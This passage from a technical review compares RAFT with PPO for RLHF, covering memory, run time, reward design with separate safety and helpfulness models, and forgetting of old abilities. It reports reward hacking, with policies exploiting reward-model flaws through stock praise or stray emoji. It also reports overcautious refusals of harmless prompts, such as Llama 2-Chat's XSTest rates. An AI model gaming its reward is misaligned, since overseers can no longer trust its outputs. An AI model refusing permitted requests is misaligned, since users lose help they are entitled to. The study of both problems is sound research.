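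RAFT's 112 GB is too much for one A40, so the trainer has to divide the weights, gradients and optimizer state among the eight cards, at 14 GB each. Dividing PPO's 252 GB the same way would take 31.5 GB per card and leave 16.5 GB for everything else. That is tight, but it makes full PPO's failure on this machine seem less like an unavoidable result of the algorithm.

### Memory with LoRA and a shared critic

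LoRA reduces memory use because it requires gradients and optimizer state only for the small added matrices. For example, adding rank-16 matrices to two of the weight matrices in each of LLaMA-7B's 32 layers gives about 8.4 million trainable parameters, which take 0.13 GB at 16 bytes each. Almost all the memory then goes to frozen weights, so the total depends mainly on how many copies of them the software keeps.

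Under LoRA, the policy is the SFT model plus added matrices, so switching those matrices off recovers the reference model without keeping a second copy in memory. If the critic is an extra output on the policy, PPO needs only one large model besides the reward model. The reward model can also be a set of added matrices on the same base.

| Arrangement, all models with 7 billion parameters | RAFT | PPO |
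|---|---|---|
| All weights trained, four separate models | 112 GB | 252 GB |
| All weights trained, critic as an output of the policy | 112 GB | 140 GB |
| LoRA, four separate models | 14.1 GB | 56.3 GB |
| LoRA, one base for policy, reference and critic | 14.1 GB | 28.1 GB |
| LoRA, one base for all four | 14.1 GB | 14.3 GB |

Measurements by Santacroce and colleagues fit the LoRA rows well. On LLaMA-7B, which has slightly fewer than 7 billion parameters, the models took 53.2 GB with LoRA and four separate copies, and 15.9 GB with LoRA and one shared base. Activations added 12.5 GB to the 53.2 GB at a batch size of one. For PPO without LoRA, they estimated 220 GB including activations, because they considered the experiment too expensive to run.

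TRL used most of these savings. According to Hugging Face's *Trainer*, the model that PPO trains has a "value head", so the critic is an output of the policy model. In Hugging Face's LLaMA recipe, the policy and reference models share one frozen base model. Dong and colleagues used the same LoRA rank, scaling and dropout as that recipe. Their PPO baseline therefore had no separate critic and probably no separate reference model. Including their 3-billion-parameter reward model, the weights would come to about 20 GB.

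They nevertheless ran out of memory when they tried PPO with reward models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. The failure with the larger model is unsurprising, because if every card holds a full copy of both models, the policy and reward model take 40 GB in 16-bit form, leaving 8 GB for generating answers and for activations. The 7-billion-parameter reward model should leave 20 GB, so the software was presumably storing some weights at higher precision or using a lot of memory for other things. Hugging Face's recipe loads the base model with one byte per weight, which would have reduced even the larger pair to 20 GB if applied to both models.

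RAFT could use the bigger reward model without such tricks, which is probably its greatest benefit from running its jobs separately. The 13-billion-parameter reward model matched human labels on 81.7% of validation pairs, compared with 75.8% for the smaller one. Dong and colleagues used the smaller model for both methods to keep the comparison fair, so their main results do not include this advantage.

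### What PPO loses by sharing weights

Sharing saves memory, but if it also made PPO worse, it would have weakened Dong and colleagues' baseline. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2024) warn in *OpenRLHF* that LoRA and a merged policy and critic can both reduce performance. They also point out that merging rules out the recommended practice of starting the critic from the reward model's weights.

LoRA appears to reduce the hardware PPO needs without worsening the results. *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* (2023) used LoRA for the PPO stage on LLaMA and needed two A100 GPUs instead of eight. The results were slightly better than those of an existing model trained with PPO in the usual way.

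The evidence on merging is more worrying. Santacroce and colleagues compared a version with separate LoRA matrices for the policy and the critic with one in which the two shared a single set. GPT-4 judged the answers, and each method's score was its average win rate against the other methods. Over four datasets, separate matrices scored 55.5%, plain SFT 48.6% and shared matrices 46.5%. The shared version scored only 40.4% on questions from Stack Exchange, but on a mixture of open assistant data that included HH-RLHF it scored 52.1%, against 51.0% for the separate version. That mixture is the dataset most like Dong and colleagues' own, so merging may not have hurt their baseline much.

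RAFT and PPO also differed in which weights they trained in the comparison. Dong and colleagues list LoRA settings for PPO but none for RAFT, which updated all the weights. In film-review experiments in an early version of the paper, RAFT did about as well with LoRA as with full training, which suggests that the difference is small. But a group that wants the lowest memory use would run RAFT with LoRA, which the main chat experiments did not test.

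### Running time

The RAFT runs took 5, 6.05 and 7.05 hours, compared with 8.7 hours for the fastest PPO run. This modest advantage is surprising because RAFT generated 16,384 answers per round with K = 8 and 65,536 with K = 32, while PPO generated only 2,048 between updates.

Dong and colleagues argue that RAFT saves computation because it trains on only a small share of the answers, and training on text costs more than running a model on it. The early version of their paper makes this concrete with a formula:

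$$\text{cost}=\text{forward passes}+2\times\text{backward passes}$$

Sampling a batch of 64 answers and training on it four times takes $64+2\times 256=576$ units of compute. By this count, a RAFT round with K = 32 takes 73,728 units, 89% of them for sampling.

The formula underestimates the time sampling takes, because it counts writing an answer as a single pass. A model can process all the tokens of an existing answer at once, but it has to write a new one token by token. An answer of 128 tokens, the maximum in these experiments, takes 128 passes in sequence. Each pass does little arithmetic but has to read all the weights from memory. Santacroce and colleagues measured 17.2 seconds of inference per sample for PPO with LoRA, compared with 1.5 seconds for updating the model, though they processed one sample at a time, which is unusually slow. Hu and colleagues profiled PPO on the 7-billion-parameter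 Llama 2 and found that generating answers took about 80% of the time.

That figure makes RAFT's speed hard to explain. Suppose a round of PPO takes 10 minutes, 8 of them for sampling. With the same software, RAFT would take 64 minutes to draw 8 answers per prompt and more than four hours to draw 32. To finish before PPO, RAFT would have to reach its final reward in less than a sixth as many rounds with K = 8, and in about a twenty-fifth as many with K = 32.

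A run with a larger K may well need fewer rounds, since each round trains on much better answers. The slowest of the three RAFT runs took only 41% longer than the fastest, although K = 32 requires four times as many answers per round as K = 8. The runs with a larger K therefore probably stopped after fewer rounds.

RAFT probably also trains faster because it makes better use of the hardware. GPUs generate text much more efficiently in large batches, and RAFT has room for them because only the policy is in memory. Hu and colleagues criticize TRL for making all the models share the GPUs, which leaves too little memory for large batches. In their early film-review experiments, Dong and colleagues generated RAFT's answers in batches but could not do the same for PPO, because TRL's estimates of the KL penalty became unstable. They suspected a temporary software problem and used the cost formula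 instead of comparing training times directly, which they said could be unfair. If the problem persisted in the chat experiments, it alone could explain the gap between 7 and 8.7 hours.

Santacroce and colleagues show how much such details matter. They kept the PPO algorithm but ran all its components on one base model. The freed memory allowed batches of four samples instead of one, and the time per sample fell from 18.8 to 6.5 seconds. That saving is much larger than the difference between RAFT and PPO in Dong and colleagues' timings.

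### Settings to tune

Dong and colleagues count four main settings for RAFT: the batch size, the share of answers to keep, the sampling temperature and an optional regularizer. They leave out the learning rate and the number of passes over the kept answers, which also matter. In the chat experiments, however, RAFT used the same learning rate as SFT, so a group that has already done SFT has a reasonable starting value.

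Hugging Face's documentation from that period lists 25 options for PPO. Many have nothing to do with learning, such as where to write the logs. Nine control parts of the algorithm that basic RAFT does not have:

- four for the KL penalty: its initial coefficient, whether it adapts during training, the target it adapts toward and how quickly it does so
- two for estimating advantages
- two clipping ranges, one for the policy and one for the critic
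- the weight of the critic's loss

By version 0.11, the list in Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* had grown to 49 entries. Several of the additions deal with instability. One skips small batches in which token probabilities have changed so much that the loss might spike, and others rescale, normalize or clip the rewards. Hu and colleagues list eleven such measures in their PPO code, including freezing the policy at first while the critic learns.

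Tuning takes less work than the number of options suggests, because most have defaults that people rarely change. For PPO, Dong and colleagues tried two learning rates, two numbers of passes over each batch and three KL coefficients, which makes twelve combinations. They tested nine RAFT settings, varying K, temperature and the KL penalty. All nine raised the reward by well over a point, which is more useful evidence of RAFT's simplicity than the number of settings tried, because someone who had picked any of them without tuning would have had a usable model.

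### Learning rates and perplexity

The stability claim rests partly on how much fluency each method loses for a given reward. Dong and colleagues tested this on film reviews by plotting reward against perplexity during training, averaged over five runs. With a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶, RAFT gained reward while perplexity changed little, and they conclude that RAFT's curve is better than PPO's. PPO failed to converge at that learning rate in more than ten attempts, so they used a rate five times as high for PPO.

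When Dong and colleagues ran RAFT at PPO's learning rate, it gave a worse trade-off than PPO. They suggest that this happened because RAFT had no explicit regularization. RAFT's smaller learning rate therefore seems to have provided much of the regularization that the KL penalty provides in PPO. RAFT has the advantage of still learning at a reasonable speed with such small steps.

The final numbers for this task don't fit the claim that RAFT has a better curve. Dong and colleagues allowed perplexity to rise by at most 5%, from 9.5 to about 9.9, and reported that reward rose from 0.10 to 0.43 with RAFT and to 1.03 with PPO. Either the paper swapped the two results, or PPO gained almost three times as much reward for the same loss of fluency. The two methods were almost level on another early task, reducing toxicity, where GPT-Neo-2.7B's toxicity score fell from 0.198 to 0.104 with RAFT and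 to 0.108 with PPO.

Santacroce and colleagues, who were trying to reduce PPO's memory use and had no reason to favor RAFT, provide better evidence that PPO is fragile. On Stack Exchange questions, their models often learned to repeat their answers. This happened with ordinary LoRA-PPO and the version with shared matrices, despite several attempts to prevent it, but not with the version that used separate matrices on one base model.

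RAFT has a different weakness. If the initial model almost never writes a good answer, even the best of its samples will not be good, and training on them will not improve the model. Dong and colleagues recommend a round of SFT on expert answers first. This adds little work for chat models, since RLHF normally begins with SFT.

### Reward hacking in the kept answers

Dong and colleagues saw clear cases of reward hacking under RAFT. In the film-review experiment, once the reward rose above 2, the model responded to most prompts with "it is a great film and I highly recommend it", whatever the review was about. The scoring model measured only how positive the text was, so this sentence still scored well. Even the examples from more carefully trained models show signs of this. The RAFT model's continuation of a review of a feel-good film says the reviewer bought the DVD because they loved the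 movie so much, and the PPO model's continuation praises the "gorgeous performances" and calls the film a must-see.

In an early chat experiment, the reward model mistakenly gave higher scores to answers that contained emoji or the "#" sign. The policy soon began to put these symbols in random places. Dong and colleagues noticed because the variety of wording in the kept answers fell quickly. They cleaned or deleted the affected answers before the SFT step.

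The clearest practical benefit of RAFT's simplicity is that the training data is easy to check. Each round produces an ordinary file of 2,048 prompts and answers, and the model learns only from that file. Someone can read a sample of it, search it for odd symbols and remove bad entries with a few lines of code. Someone using PPO can also log answers and change the reward, but must decide how large a penalty to give each fault. In PPO, answers also affect the model to different degrees, so it is harder to tell from the logs what the model is learning.

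Inspection only catches faults that people can see, such as emoji in the middle of a sentence. A fluent answer with a false claim about tax law looks just like a good one. Removing an exploit also leaves the reward model unchanged, so the policy may find another in the next round.

### Noisy and weak reward models

Dong and colleagues also tested both methods with unreliable scores. In one test, they added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every score. In others, they added the noise and a bias between −0.75 and 1 to the scores for only a fifth of the prompts or a fifth of the answers. PPO learned much more slowly and reached a lower true reward, while RAFT with K = 32 was affected far less.

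A short calculation shows why. If the true scores for one prompt have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and the noise has one of 1, the answer with the highest noisy score beats the average true score by about

$$2.07\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}$$

for K = 32. With $\sigma=1$, the gain falls from 2.07 to 1.46. The trainer often picks the wrong answer, but usually still a good one. A bias shared by all answers to a prompt cancels out.

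The test put PPO at an unnecessary disadvantage. Dong and colleagues normally subtract a constant from the rewards so that PPO's reward starts near zero, a step they say typically makes it more stable, but they left it out of this test. RAFT did not need this step, which is an advantage, but anyone who uses PPO seriously would have included it.

In another experiment, Dong and colleagues trained small, weak reward models on top of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and GPT-Neo, with 1.3 billion. They used these to train policies with RAFT and PPO, and tracked how their usual 3-billion-parameter reward model scored the same policies. With both methods, the stronger model's score rose at first and then fell, while the weak model's score kept rising or stayed high.

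With the GPT-2 reward model, RAFT reached a much higher peak than PPO on both scores, but the stronger model's score then dropped considerably. With the GPT-Neo reward model, which agreed more closely with the stronger one, RAFT's peak was only slightly higher than PPO's and the later decline was much smaller. So RAFT gains more than PPO from a poor reward model if training is stopped in time, but can otherwise lose much of that gain.

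The stronger model's score typically began to fall when the weak model's score slowed down or leveled off, so RAFT's rule of training until the reward levels off would have stopped these runs too late. Dong and colleagues recommend stopping early, but that requires a measure other than the training reward, such as a second reward model or regular human checks. The stronger model agreed with people on only about three-quarters of comparisons, so the quality of the answers may have started to fall before its scores did.

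### How the cost comparison had changed by 2026

Much of RAFT's memory advantage over PPO came from not having a critic, and many later algorithms don't have one either. RLOO and GRPO compare each answer with the other answers to the same prompt, so they train only the policy. When all weights are trained, this reduces total memory from 252 GB to 140 GB. OpenRLHF, an open training toolkit, also drops the reference model when the KL coefficient is zero, which saves another 14 GB. If a program checks the answers, as it can in mathematics, no reward model is needed either, and the total falls to 112 GB, the same as for RAFT.

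Software now also lets other algorithms run the jobs separately. In OpenRLHF's standard example, PPO's four models and the engine that generates text share the same eight GPUs, and idle parts can release their memory. PPO still has a second model to train, but it no longer has to keep everything loaded at once. The claim that RAFT needs only one model in memory should therefore carry little weight in a choice between methods in 2026.

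Generation has also become faster. Hu and colleagues used vLLM, a fast text-generation engine, in their toolkit. With a 7-billion-parameter model and 1,024 prompts, generation took 263 seconds, compared with 590 seconds in a tuned version of the older DeepSpeed-Chat. Generation made up 56% of their toolkit's total time, down from 80% in their earlier profile. RAFT benefits more than PPO from such engines because it spends a larger share of its time on sampling.

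RAFT still spends less time on training than RLOO or GRPO. All three draw several answers per prompt, but RAFT trains only on the best one. In Hu and colleagues' timings, 1,024 answers took 263 seconds to generate and 171 seconds to train on once. At that rate, with K = 8 answers per prompt, an algorithm that trains once on every answer would need very roughly 3,470 seconds for 1,024 prompts. RAFT, training twice on one answer per prompt, would need about 2,450 seconds, or 30% less. With K = 32 the saving is 37%. The training time was measured with PPO, which also trains a critic, so RLOO and GRPO might be somewhat faster than this estimate.

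The saving shrinks when answers are long. According to a 2025 post on the vLLM site, generation takes up to 90% of training time for models that write long chains of reasoning. At 90%, eliminating everything else would save only 10% of the time. The number of answers an algorithm needs to generate then matters more than the number it trains on. In September 2026, OpenRLHF added FlashREINFORCE, an algorithm that trains agents without a critic and generates one answer per prompt. RAFT with per-prompt ranking needs at least two, because it has to choose between them.

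## Selecting answers with separate safety and helpfulness reward models, from July 2023

RAFT ranks answers by a single reward score, so that score has to reflect the trade-off between helpfulness and safety. In July 2023, Meta released Llama 2-Chat, a family of open chat models with up to 70 billion parameters. To train them, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023, *Llama 2*) used one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, and did most of the RLHF by rejection-sampling fine-tuning.

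### What a single score hides

A reward model trained on HH-RLHF learns from two kinds of comparison that often conflict. The preferred answer in the helpfulness data is usually the one that does more of what the user asked, while in the red-teaming data it is often the one that declines.

The rewards in Dong and colleagues' comparison of RAFT with PPO on HH-RLHF are averages over all prompts, so they can't show whether a gain came from better help or from more refusals. Suppose half the test prompts are ordinary and half are risky, and training changes a model's average reward from 2.0 to 1.6 on the ordinary prompts and from 0.0 to 0.8 on the risky ones. The overall average rises from 1.0 to 1.2, although the model has become worse at ordinary requests.

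With one score for both safety and helpfulness, the mix of training data sets the balance between them. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) points out that Bai and colleagues had to use more helpfulness prompts than harmlessness prompts because of the tension between the two goals. Anyone who wants a different balance has to change the data and start again. Two scores make the choice explicit, and RAFT makes it easy to revise because the trainer has already saved the answers and their scores. Trying another balance takes a new ranking and another round of SFT, but no new sampling.

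### Meta's two reward models

Meta's annotators wrote a prompt, compared answers from two versions of the model, and recorded which was better and by how much. They judged helpfulness and safety in separate tasks with separate instructions, because an answer can be both helpful and unsafe, such as directions for making a bomb. They produced about 1.4 million comparisons in 14 batches, more than twelve times as many as Dong and colleagues used.

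In the safety task, they also marked whether each answer was safe. Both answers were unsafe in 35% of the comparisons, both were safe in 47%, and only the preferred answer was safe in the remaining 18%. A reward model that learns only from comparisons would treat the better of two unsafe answers as a good one, so Touvron and colleagues added a term to the safety model's loss to train it to tell safe answers from unsafe ones. This raised the share of unsafe answers the model detected from 73% to 90%, using a cutoff of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

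Touvron and colleagues argue that a single reward model would have a harder task, because it would have to recognize adversarial prompts as well as rank answers. The table shows how often each of their reward models matched the human choice.

| Test comparisons | Safety model | Helpfulness model |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, safety | 64.5% | 62.8% |
| Meta, helpfulness | 56.2% | 63.2% |
| Anthropic, harmlessness | 74.7% | 71.0% |
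| Anthropic, helpfulness | 55.4% | 72.0% |

The safety model judges helpfulness only slightly better than chance, so it is unsuitable for use alone. The need for a separate safety model is less obvious, because the helpfulness model judges safety almost as well. The helpfulness model's training data included some of Meta's safety comparisons, so it roughly approximates a combined model, but Touvron and colleagues don't report a test of one model trained fully on both kinds of data. The best evidence for using two models is that when annotators found one answer significantly better on safety, the safety model disagreed with them 5.7% of the time and the helpfulness model 10.1%.

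### The rule for combining the scores

Let $R_s$ be the safety score and $R_h$ the helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1. Touvron and colleagues had tagged the prompts that might provoke unsafe answers, and their combined reward is

$$R_c(x,y)=\begin{cases}R_s(x,y) & \text{if } x \text{ is tagged, or } R_s(x,y)<0.15\\[2pt] R_h(x,y) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

An answer's reward is its safety score if the prompt is tagged or if that score is below 0.15. Otherwise, the reward is its helpfulness score. On Meta's safety test data, 89% of the answers below the 0.15 cutoff were unsafe, but the cutoff caught only 55% of the unsafe answers.

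Touvron and colleagues then convert the combined score back to an unbounded scale and standardize it, which keeps PPO stable and balances the score against the KL penalty. Both steps are unnecessary for ranking answers to the same prompt, because they don't change the order.

They give this rule only for PPO. For rejection sampling, they write that they scored answers with "the best reward model accessible at the time", but not how they weighed the two scores or how many answers they drew per prompt. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says that the literature poorly documents the practical details of rejection sampling, including the choice of prompts and reward model.

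### An example with four answers

Suppose a user asks what dose of a painkiller is dangerous, and the model writes four answers. The score pairs for A and C below are real but come from other prompts. Meta's reward models gave A's scores to a refusal to help cheat car buyers, and C's to an explanation of how people set up Ponzi schemes. The other two pairs are invented.

| Answer | Safety | Helpfulness | Sum | Product |
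|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: declines to answer | 0.95 | 0.20 | 1.15 | 0.19 |
| B: gives the limit on the label, the signs of an overdose and a poison helpline | 0.62 | 0.50 | 1.12 | 0.31 |
| C: states the dangerous dose with no warning | 0.21 | 0.98 | 1.19 | 0.21 |
| D: states the dose and adds that most people can safely exceed it | 0.10 | 0.99 | 1.09 | 0.10 |

The trainer keeps one of the four, and the choice depends heavily on the rule:

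| Rule | Answer kept |
|---|---|
| Highest helpfulness | D |
| Highest sum | C |
| Highest helpfulness among answers with a safety score of at least 0.5 | B |
| Llama 2's rule, prompt tagged as risky | A |
| Llama 2's rule, prompt not tagged | C |
| Highest product | B |

Most people would probably want a chat model to give answer B. Llama 2's rule selects the refusal if the prompt is tagged and the bare number if it isn't, so it never selects B. A model trained on many such choices would learn to refuse prompts that resemble the tagged ones.

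The sum fails for a different reason. No set of weights selects B, because B is moderately good on both scores and either A or C always has a higher weighted sum. Giving safety more weight moves the choice from C straight to A, and giving it much less moves the choice to D. The sum also depends on the relative scale of the two reward models' scores. If the safety scores were twice as large, A would win with 2.10. Ranking per prompt makes scale irrelevant when there is one reward, but scale matters again when the trainer adds two rewards.

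A safety threshold selects B here, but it needs scores that are comparable across prompts, which training on comparisons alone doesn't provide. Meta's extra loss term for safe and unsafe answers makes a fixed cutoff reasonable. The choice of cutoff still matters, because 0.15 would let C through and 0.7 would leave only the refusal.

The product favors answers that do fairly well on both scores. If each score is the sigmoid of a raw reward, ranking answers by the product is the same as ranking them by the sum of the log-sigmoids of the raw rewards. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* proposes using this sum after subtracting a reference value from each raw reward, such as the median for the SFT model's answers. The sum is meant to approximate a logical AND, where an answer succeeds only if it beats the SFT median on both helpfulness and harmlessness. By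 that standard, the transformed sum did better than a plain sum. The result is relevant to how RAFT selects answers because the experiments covered best-of-K sampling as well as RLHF.

Llama 2's rule also compares safety and helpfulness scores as if they measured the same thing. On an untagged prompt, an unsafe answer with a safety score of 0.14 therefore outranks a safe answer with a helpfulness score of 0.10. This matters only if every safe answer is very unhelpful, which should be rare when K is large.

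A large K brings its own risk, however. Suppose 2% of the answers to untagged prompts are unsafe, and the cutoff misses 45% of those, as it did on Meta's test data. Then 0.9% of all answers are unsafe and still pass. Among 32 independent answers to a prompt, the chance that at least one is of this kind is

$$1-(1-0.009)^{32}\approx 25\%$$

The trainer keeps such an answer only if it also has the highest helpfulness score. But as the Ponzi example shows, unsafe answers can score very well on helpfulness. Someone who increases K to get better answers should therefore recheck the kept answers for safety.

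### Four versions without PPO

Touvron and colleagues trained five successive RLHF versions, V1 to V5. Up to V4 they used only rejection-sampling fine-tuning. For V5 they also ran PPO on the model that rejection sampling had produced.

RAFT draws a few thousand prompts at a time and updates the model after each batch. Touvron and colleagues instead sampled answers from the latest model for a whole collection of prompts, then used them to train the next version, starting again from the base model. They also retrained the reward models as they collected new comparisons of the latest model's answers, while RAFT keeps the same reward model throughout. To check whether rewards and human preferences were drifting apart, they scored the models with a separate reward model trained on public data. Dong and colleagues' experiments with weak reward models show the need for this kind of second measure.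 Touvron and colleagues saw no sign of drift, and suggest that updating the reward models may have helped.

The best sampling temperature changed during training. After RLHF it was between 1.2 and 1.3 for 10 to 100 answers per prompt, above the 1.0 at which Dong and colleagues warned of random symbols. RLHF had probably made the model more certain of its answers, so it needed a higher temperature to produce the same variety. The temperature that suits the first round of training may therefore not suit later rounds.

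Touvron and colleagues sampled answers only from the 70-billion-parameter model. They trained the smaller models on the selected answers and left the effect on those models to be studied in later work. Dong and colleagues had likewise trained GPT-Neo on answers from LLaMA-7B.

V3 already beat ChatGPT on more than half the test prompts for both helpfulness and safety, as scored by Meta's own reward models. Much of the improvement had therefore come from rejection-sampling fine-tuning, before Meta used PPO. However, Meta had trained Llama 2-Chat to score well on these reward models. When GPT-4 was the judge, the final version's margin was smaller, though it still won more than 60% of comparisons.

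### Human ratings of helpfulness and safety

Three human raters compared each pair of answers on about 4,000 prompts. The 70B model won 36% of its comparisons with ChatGPT, tied 31.5% and lost 32.5%. In this test, ChatGPT received Llama 2-Chat's system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. Llama 2-Chat's win rate rose to 44% when ChatGPT received no system prompt. The 34B model won more than 75% of its comparisons with Vicuna-33B and Falcon-40B, two open chat models of similar size.

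So Llama 2-Chat was about level with the ChatGPT of early 2023 on these prompts, which included no coding or reasoning tasks. The raters chose the answer that was more "helpful while also being safe and honest", so this test of helpfulness combined helpfulness and safety in one judgment. The raters agreed with each other only moderately.

The safety evaluation used about 2,000 adversarial prompts and a five-point scale. An answer counted as a violation if most of its three raters gave it 1 or 2. Llama 2-Chat had a violation rate similar to or lower than those of the other models. The 34B Llama 2-Chat model and Falcon both had rates of about 4%, but Falcon's low rate came from answers of one or two sentences that were often unhelpful, and its average rating was much lower.

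Llama 2-Chat did somewhat worse on unqualified advice, such as medical or financial, than on other kinds of risk, partly because it sometimes left out a disclaimer. Touvron and colleagues warn that the evaluation's content standards probably favor their own models.

The safety results can't be attributed to reward-ranked selection alone, because Touvron and colleagues at Meta also used human-written safe answers and context distillation. In context distillation, the model answers a risky prompt after an instruction to be responsible, then trains on that answer without the instruction. This sometimes replaced a good answer with a vague one. They fixed the problem by keeping the new answer only if the safety model scored it above the original, which amounts to choosing the better of two answers by safety score.

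### False refusals

To see whether safety training makes models less helpful, Touvron and colleagues trained six models on the same set of about 900,000 helpfulness examples, and varied the safety data from none to all of about 100,000 examples. As the safety data increased, the average safety score rose considerably, while the average helpfulness score stayed about the same.

The averages didn't show that the models refused more harmless requests with more safety data. These refusals remained very rare on ordinary helpfulness prompts, at about 0.05% even with all the safety data. They were much more common on 210 borderline prompts that only look dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a sweet. Separate safety and helpfulness scores therefore don't remove the need to test specifically for refusals of harmless requests.

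*XSTest* (2023), an outside test, contains 250 safe prompts designed to resemble unsafe ones. Llama 2-Chat fully refused 38% of them and partly refused another 21.6%, while GPT-4 fully refused 6.4% and partly refused 2%. The two-model design didn't prevent this overcaution, and the rule of ignoring helpfulness on every tagged prompt may have contributed to it.

Training may not explain all of these refusals. In the same test, adding a system prompt with safety instructions raised a Mistral model's rate of full refusals from almost zero to 9.6% of the prompts. Meta's default system prompt for Llama 2-Chat also includes an instruction to avoid "harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous, or illegal content", so it may have had a similar effect.

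Newer models refuse fewer safe requests, but the trade-off remains. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) tested four models on a different set of 340 safe prompts and found that DeepSeek-R1 refused 3.9% of them and Llama-3.3 refused 5.4%. Those two models refused only 81.3% and 83.8% of the unsafe prompts. Qwen2-VL had the highest refusal rate on both safe and unsafe prompts, refusing 90.9% of the unsafe ones.

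### Letting the user set the balance

Llama 2's rule sets the same balance between safety and helpfulness for every user. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences*, built a variant of RAFT that lets users choose the balance between two goals, helpfulness and verbosity. The study is therefore evidence about selecting answers with two scores, but not about safety.

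The user's preference is a pair of weights $(v_1,v_2)$ with $v_1^2+v_2^2=1$, and the reward is

$$R(x,v,y)=v_1\,r_{\text{help}}(x,y)+v_2\,r_{\text{verb}}(x,y)$$

With weights of 0.8 for helpfulness and −0.6 for verbosity, a long answer that scores 70 for helpfulness and 60 for verbosity gets 20 points. A shorter answer that scores 60 for helpfulness and 40 for verbosity gets 24 and wins. With weights of 1 and 0, the long answer wins.

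Wang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, an open model, on prompts from UltraFeedback, a dataset of 64,000 prompts with answers rated by GPT-4. In most rounds, they drew five pairs of weights for each prompt, sampled 16 answers for each pair, and kept the one with the highest reward. They wrote the weights into the system prompt before the SFT step so the model learned to connect the numbers with the style of answer. Each of the four rounds took about 60 GPU hours.

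Wang and colleagues compared the resulting model with a version of Mistral-7B trained by direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. On their own reward model's scores, the RAFT variant balanced helpfulness and verbosity better than DPO, and each round improved on the one before. When GPT-4 Turbo judged the answers on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of 805 prompts, the variant was only competitive with DPO. They suggest that their reward model and GPT-4 Turbo have different preferences.

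The method could use a safety score in place of verbosity, but it wouldn't suit a developer who doesn't want users to turn safety down. It also uses a weighted sum, which can't select an answer like B in the painkiller example. Wang and colleagues warn that a reward model that fails to recognize harmful content could lead the trained model to produce it.

### Separate rewards in later reinforcement learning

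Later projects also used separate rewards, but often with reinforcement learning algorithms instead of RAFT. Their results are more informative about reward design, which someone using RAFT could copy, than about how well RAFT would perform with those rewards.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a helpfulness model trained on 66,000 pairs of answers and a safety model trained on 106,000 prompts with answers labeled safe or unsafe. Each general query belongs to either the helpfulness dataset or the safety dataset, and only the matching model scores its answers. This is similar to Llama 2's use of tags, but without the 0.15 cutoff. Because the safety model learns from labels for single answers, its scores should be easier to compare across prompts than scores learned from pairs.

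*Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) has the most direct evidence that separate rewards help. It trains a reasoning model with GRPO, using a harmfulness score for harmful prompts and a general preference score for harmless ones. This gave a better trade-off between safety and refusals than using the preference score for every prompt. The training data also included ambiguous prompts to discourage needless refusals.

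When prompts are sorted into two groups, a refusal still gets full marks on any prompt in the risky group. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) instead scores every answer to a safety-related prompt for both safety and helpfulness. An answer with a safety score of zero gets no reward however helpful it is, and an unhelpful answer gets a low reward even if it is safe. Helpfulness includes offering a safe alternative when the model shouldn't do what the user asked. The product of the two scores in the painkiller example works in much the same way, and it selected the answer that gave the label's limit and the helpline.

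Reshaping one of the scores can also help. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) penalizes very harmful answers more heavily before adding the harmlessness and helpfulness scores. An automated judge preferred the resulting model to one trained on the plain sum 75% of the time for harmlessness and 52% of the time for helpfulness, so the gain in safety did not reduce helpfulness by this measure.

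### Rhymes, reading and translation

Training on selected answers can also damage abilities that neither reward model measures. Touvron and colleagues noticed that V3 was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming lines in poems. Until then, they had trained each version only on answers from the previous one. From then on, they included the best answers from all earlier versions. They report, without giving figures, that this fixed the problem and considerably improved performance.

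A plausible explanation is that each version started from the base model and learned only what was in its training answers. If V2 rhymed slightly less often than V1, and the reward models didn't penalize the difference, V3 would have had fewer rhymes to learn from. Keeping older answers preserves the earlier rhymes in the training data, and it takes little extra work because the answers already exist.

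Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) measured such losses under RAFT in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*. The group included several of RAFT's authors, who had little reason to exaggerate its faults. They ran ten rounds on OpenLLaMA-3B with LMFlow and HH-RLHF, choosing the best of 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts in every round. They used a single reward, so the study can't show whether its safety part or its helpfulness part caused the losses.

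As the reward rose, scores on reading comprehension and French-to-English translation declined steadily. Scores on common-sense questions rose at first and then fell. Lin and colleagues call the overall loss pronounced, but they show RAFT's losses only in plots.

They tried several remedies, including stopping after fewer rounds, penalizing changes to the weights, using LoRA, and training the model to stay close to the starting model's predictions. All of them preserved more of the old abilities but gave up some reward. The best trade-off usually came from simply averaging the weights of the models before and after RAFT:

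$$\theta_{\text{avg}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{before}}+\alpha\,\theta_{\text{after}}$$

This needs no further training, so a small group can try several values of $\alpha$ in an afternoon. Lin and colleagues recommend 0.2 and report that it reduces the losses without hurting the reward. By their formula, that would make the average 80% the old model, and it would then be surprising that the reward didn't suffer. It therefore makes sense to test values at both ends of the range. Lin and colleagues also got better results by letting $\alpha$ differ between the lower, middle and upper layers of the network.

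Mixing in old training data worked less well. Lin and colleagues added up to four times as much pre-training text as RAFT data, which beat averaging on reading comprehension but not on common sense or translation. Even that much text was a tiny part of the original 1.2 trillion tokens, so it may not have covered many of the abilities they wanted to protect. Wang and colleagues mixed in less old data, with original UltraFeedback answers making up about 15% of each round's training data. They don't report a run without these answers, so it is unclear how much the answers helped.

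DPO and PPO also lost old abilities. RAFT kept more of them than DPO at a given reward, although Lin and colleagues consider the comparison unfair because DPO doesn't optimize the reward directly. A larger KL penalty reduced the forgetting in PPO but again did worse than averaging. Many PPO runs also collapsed, and in some the model suddenly refused to answer questions.

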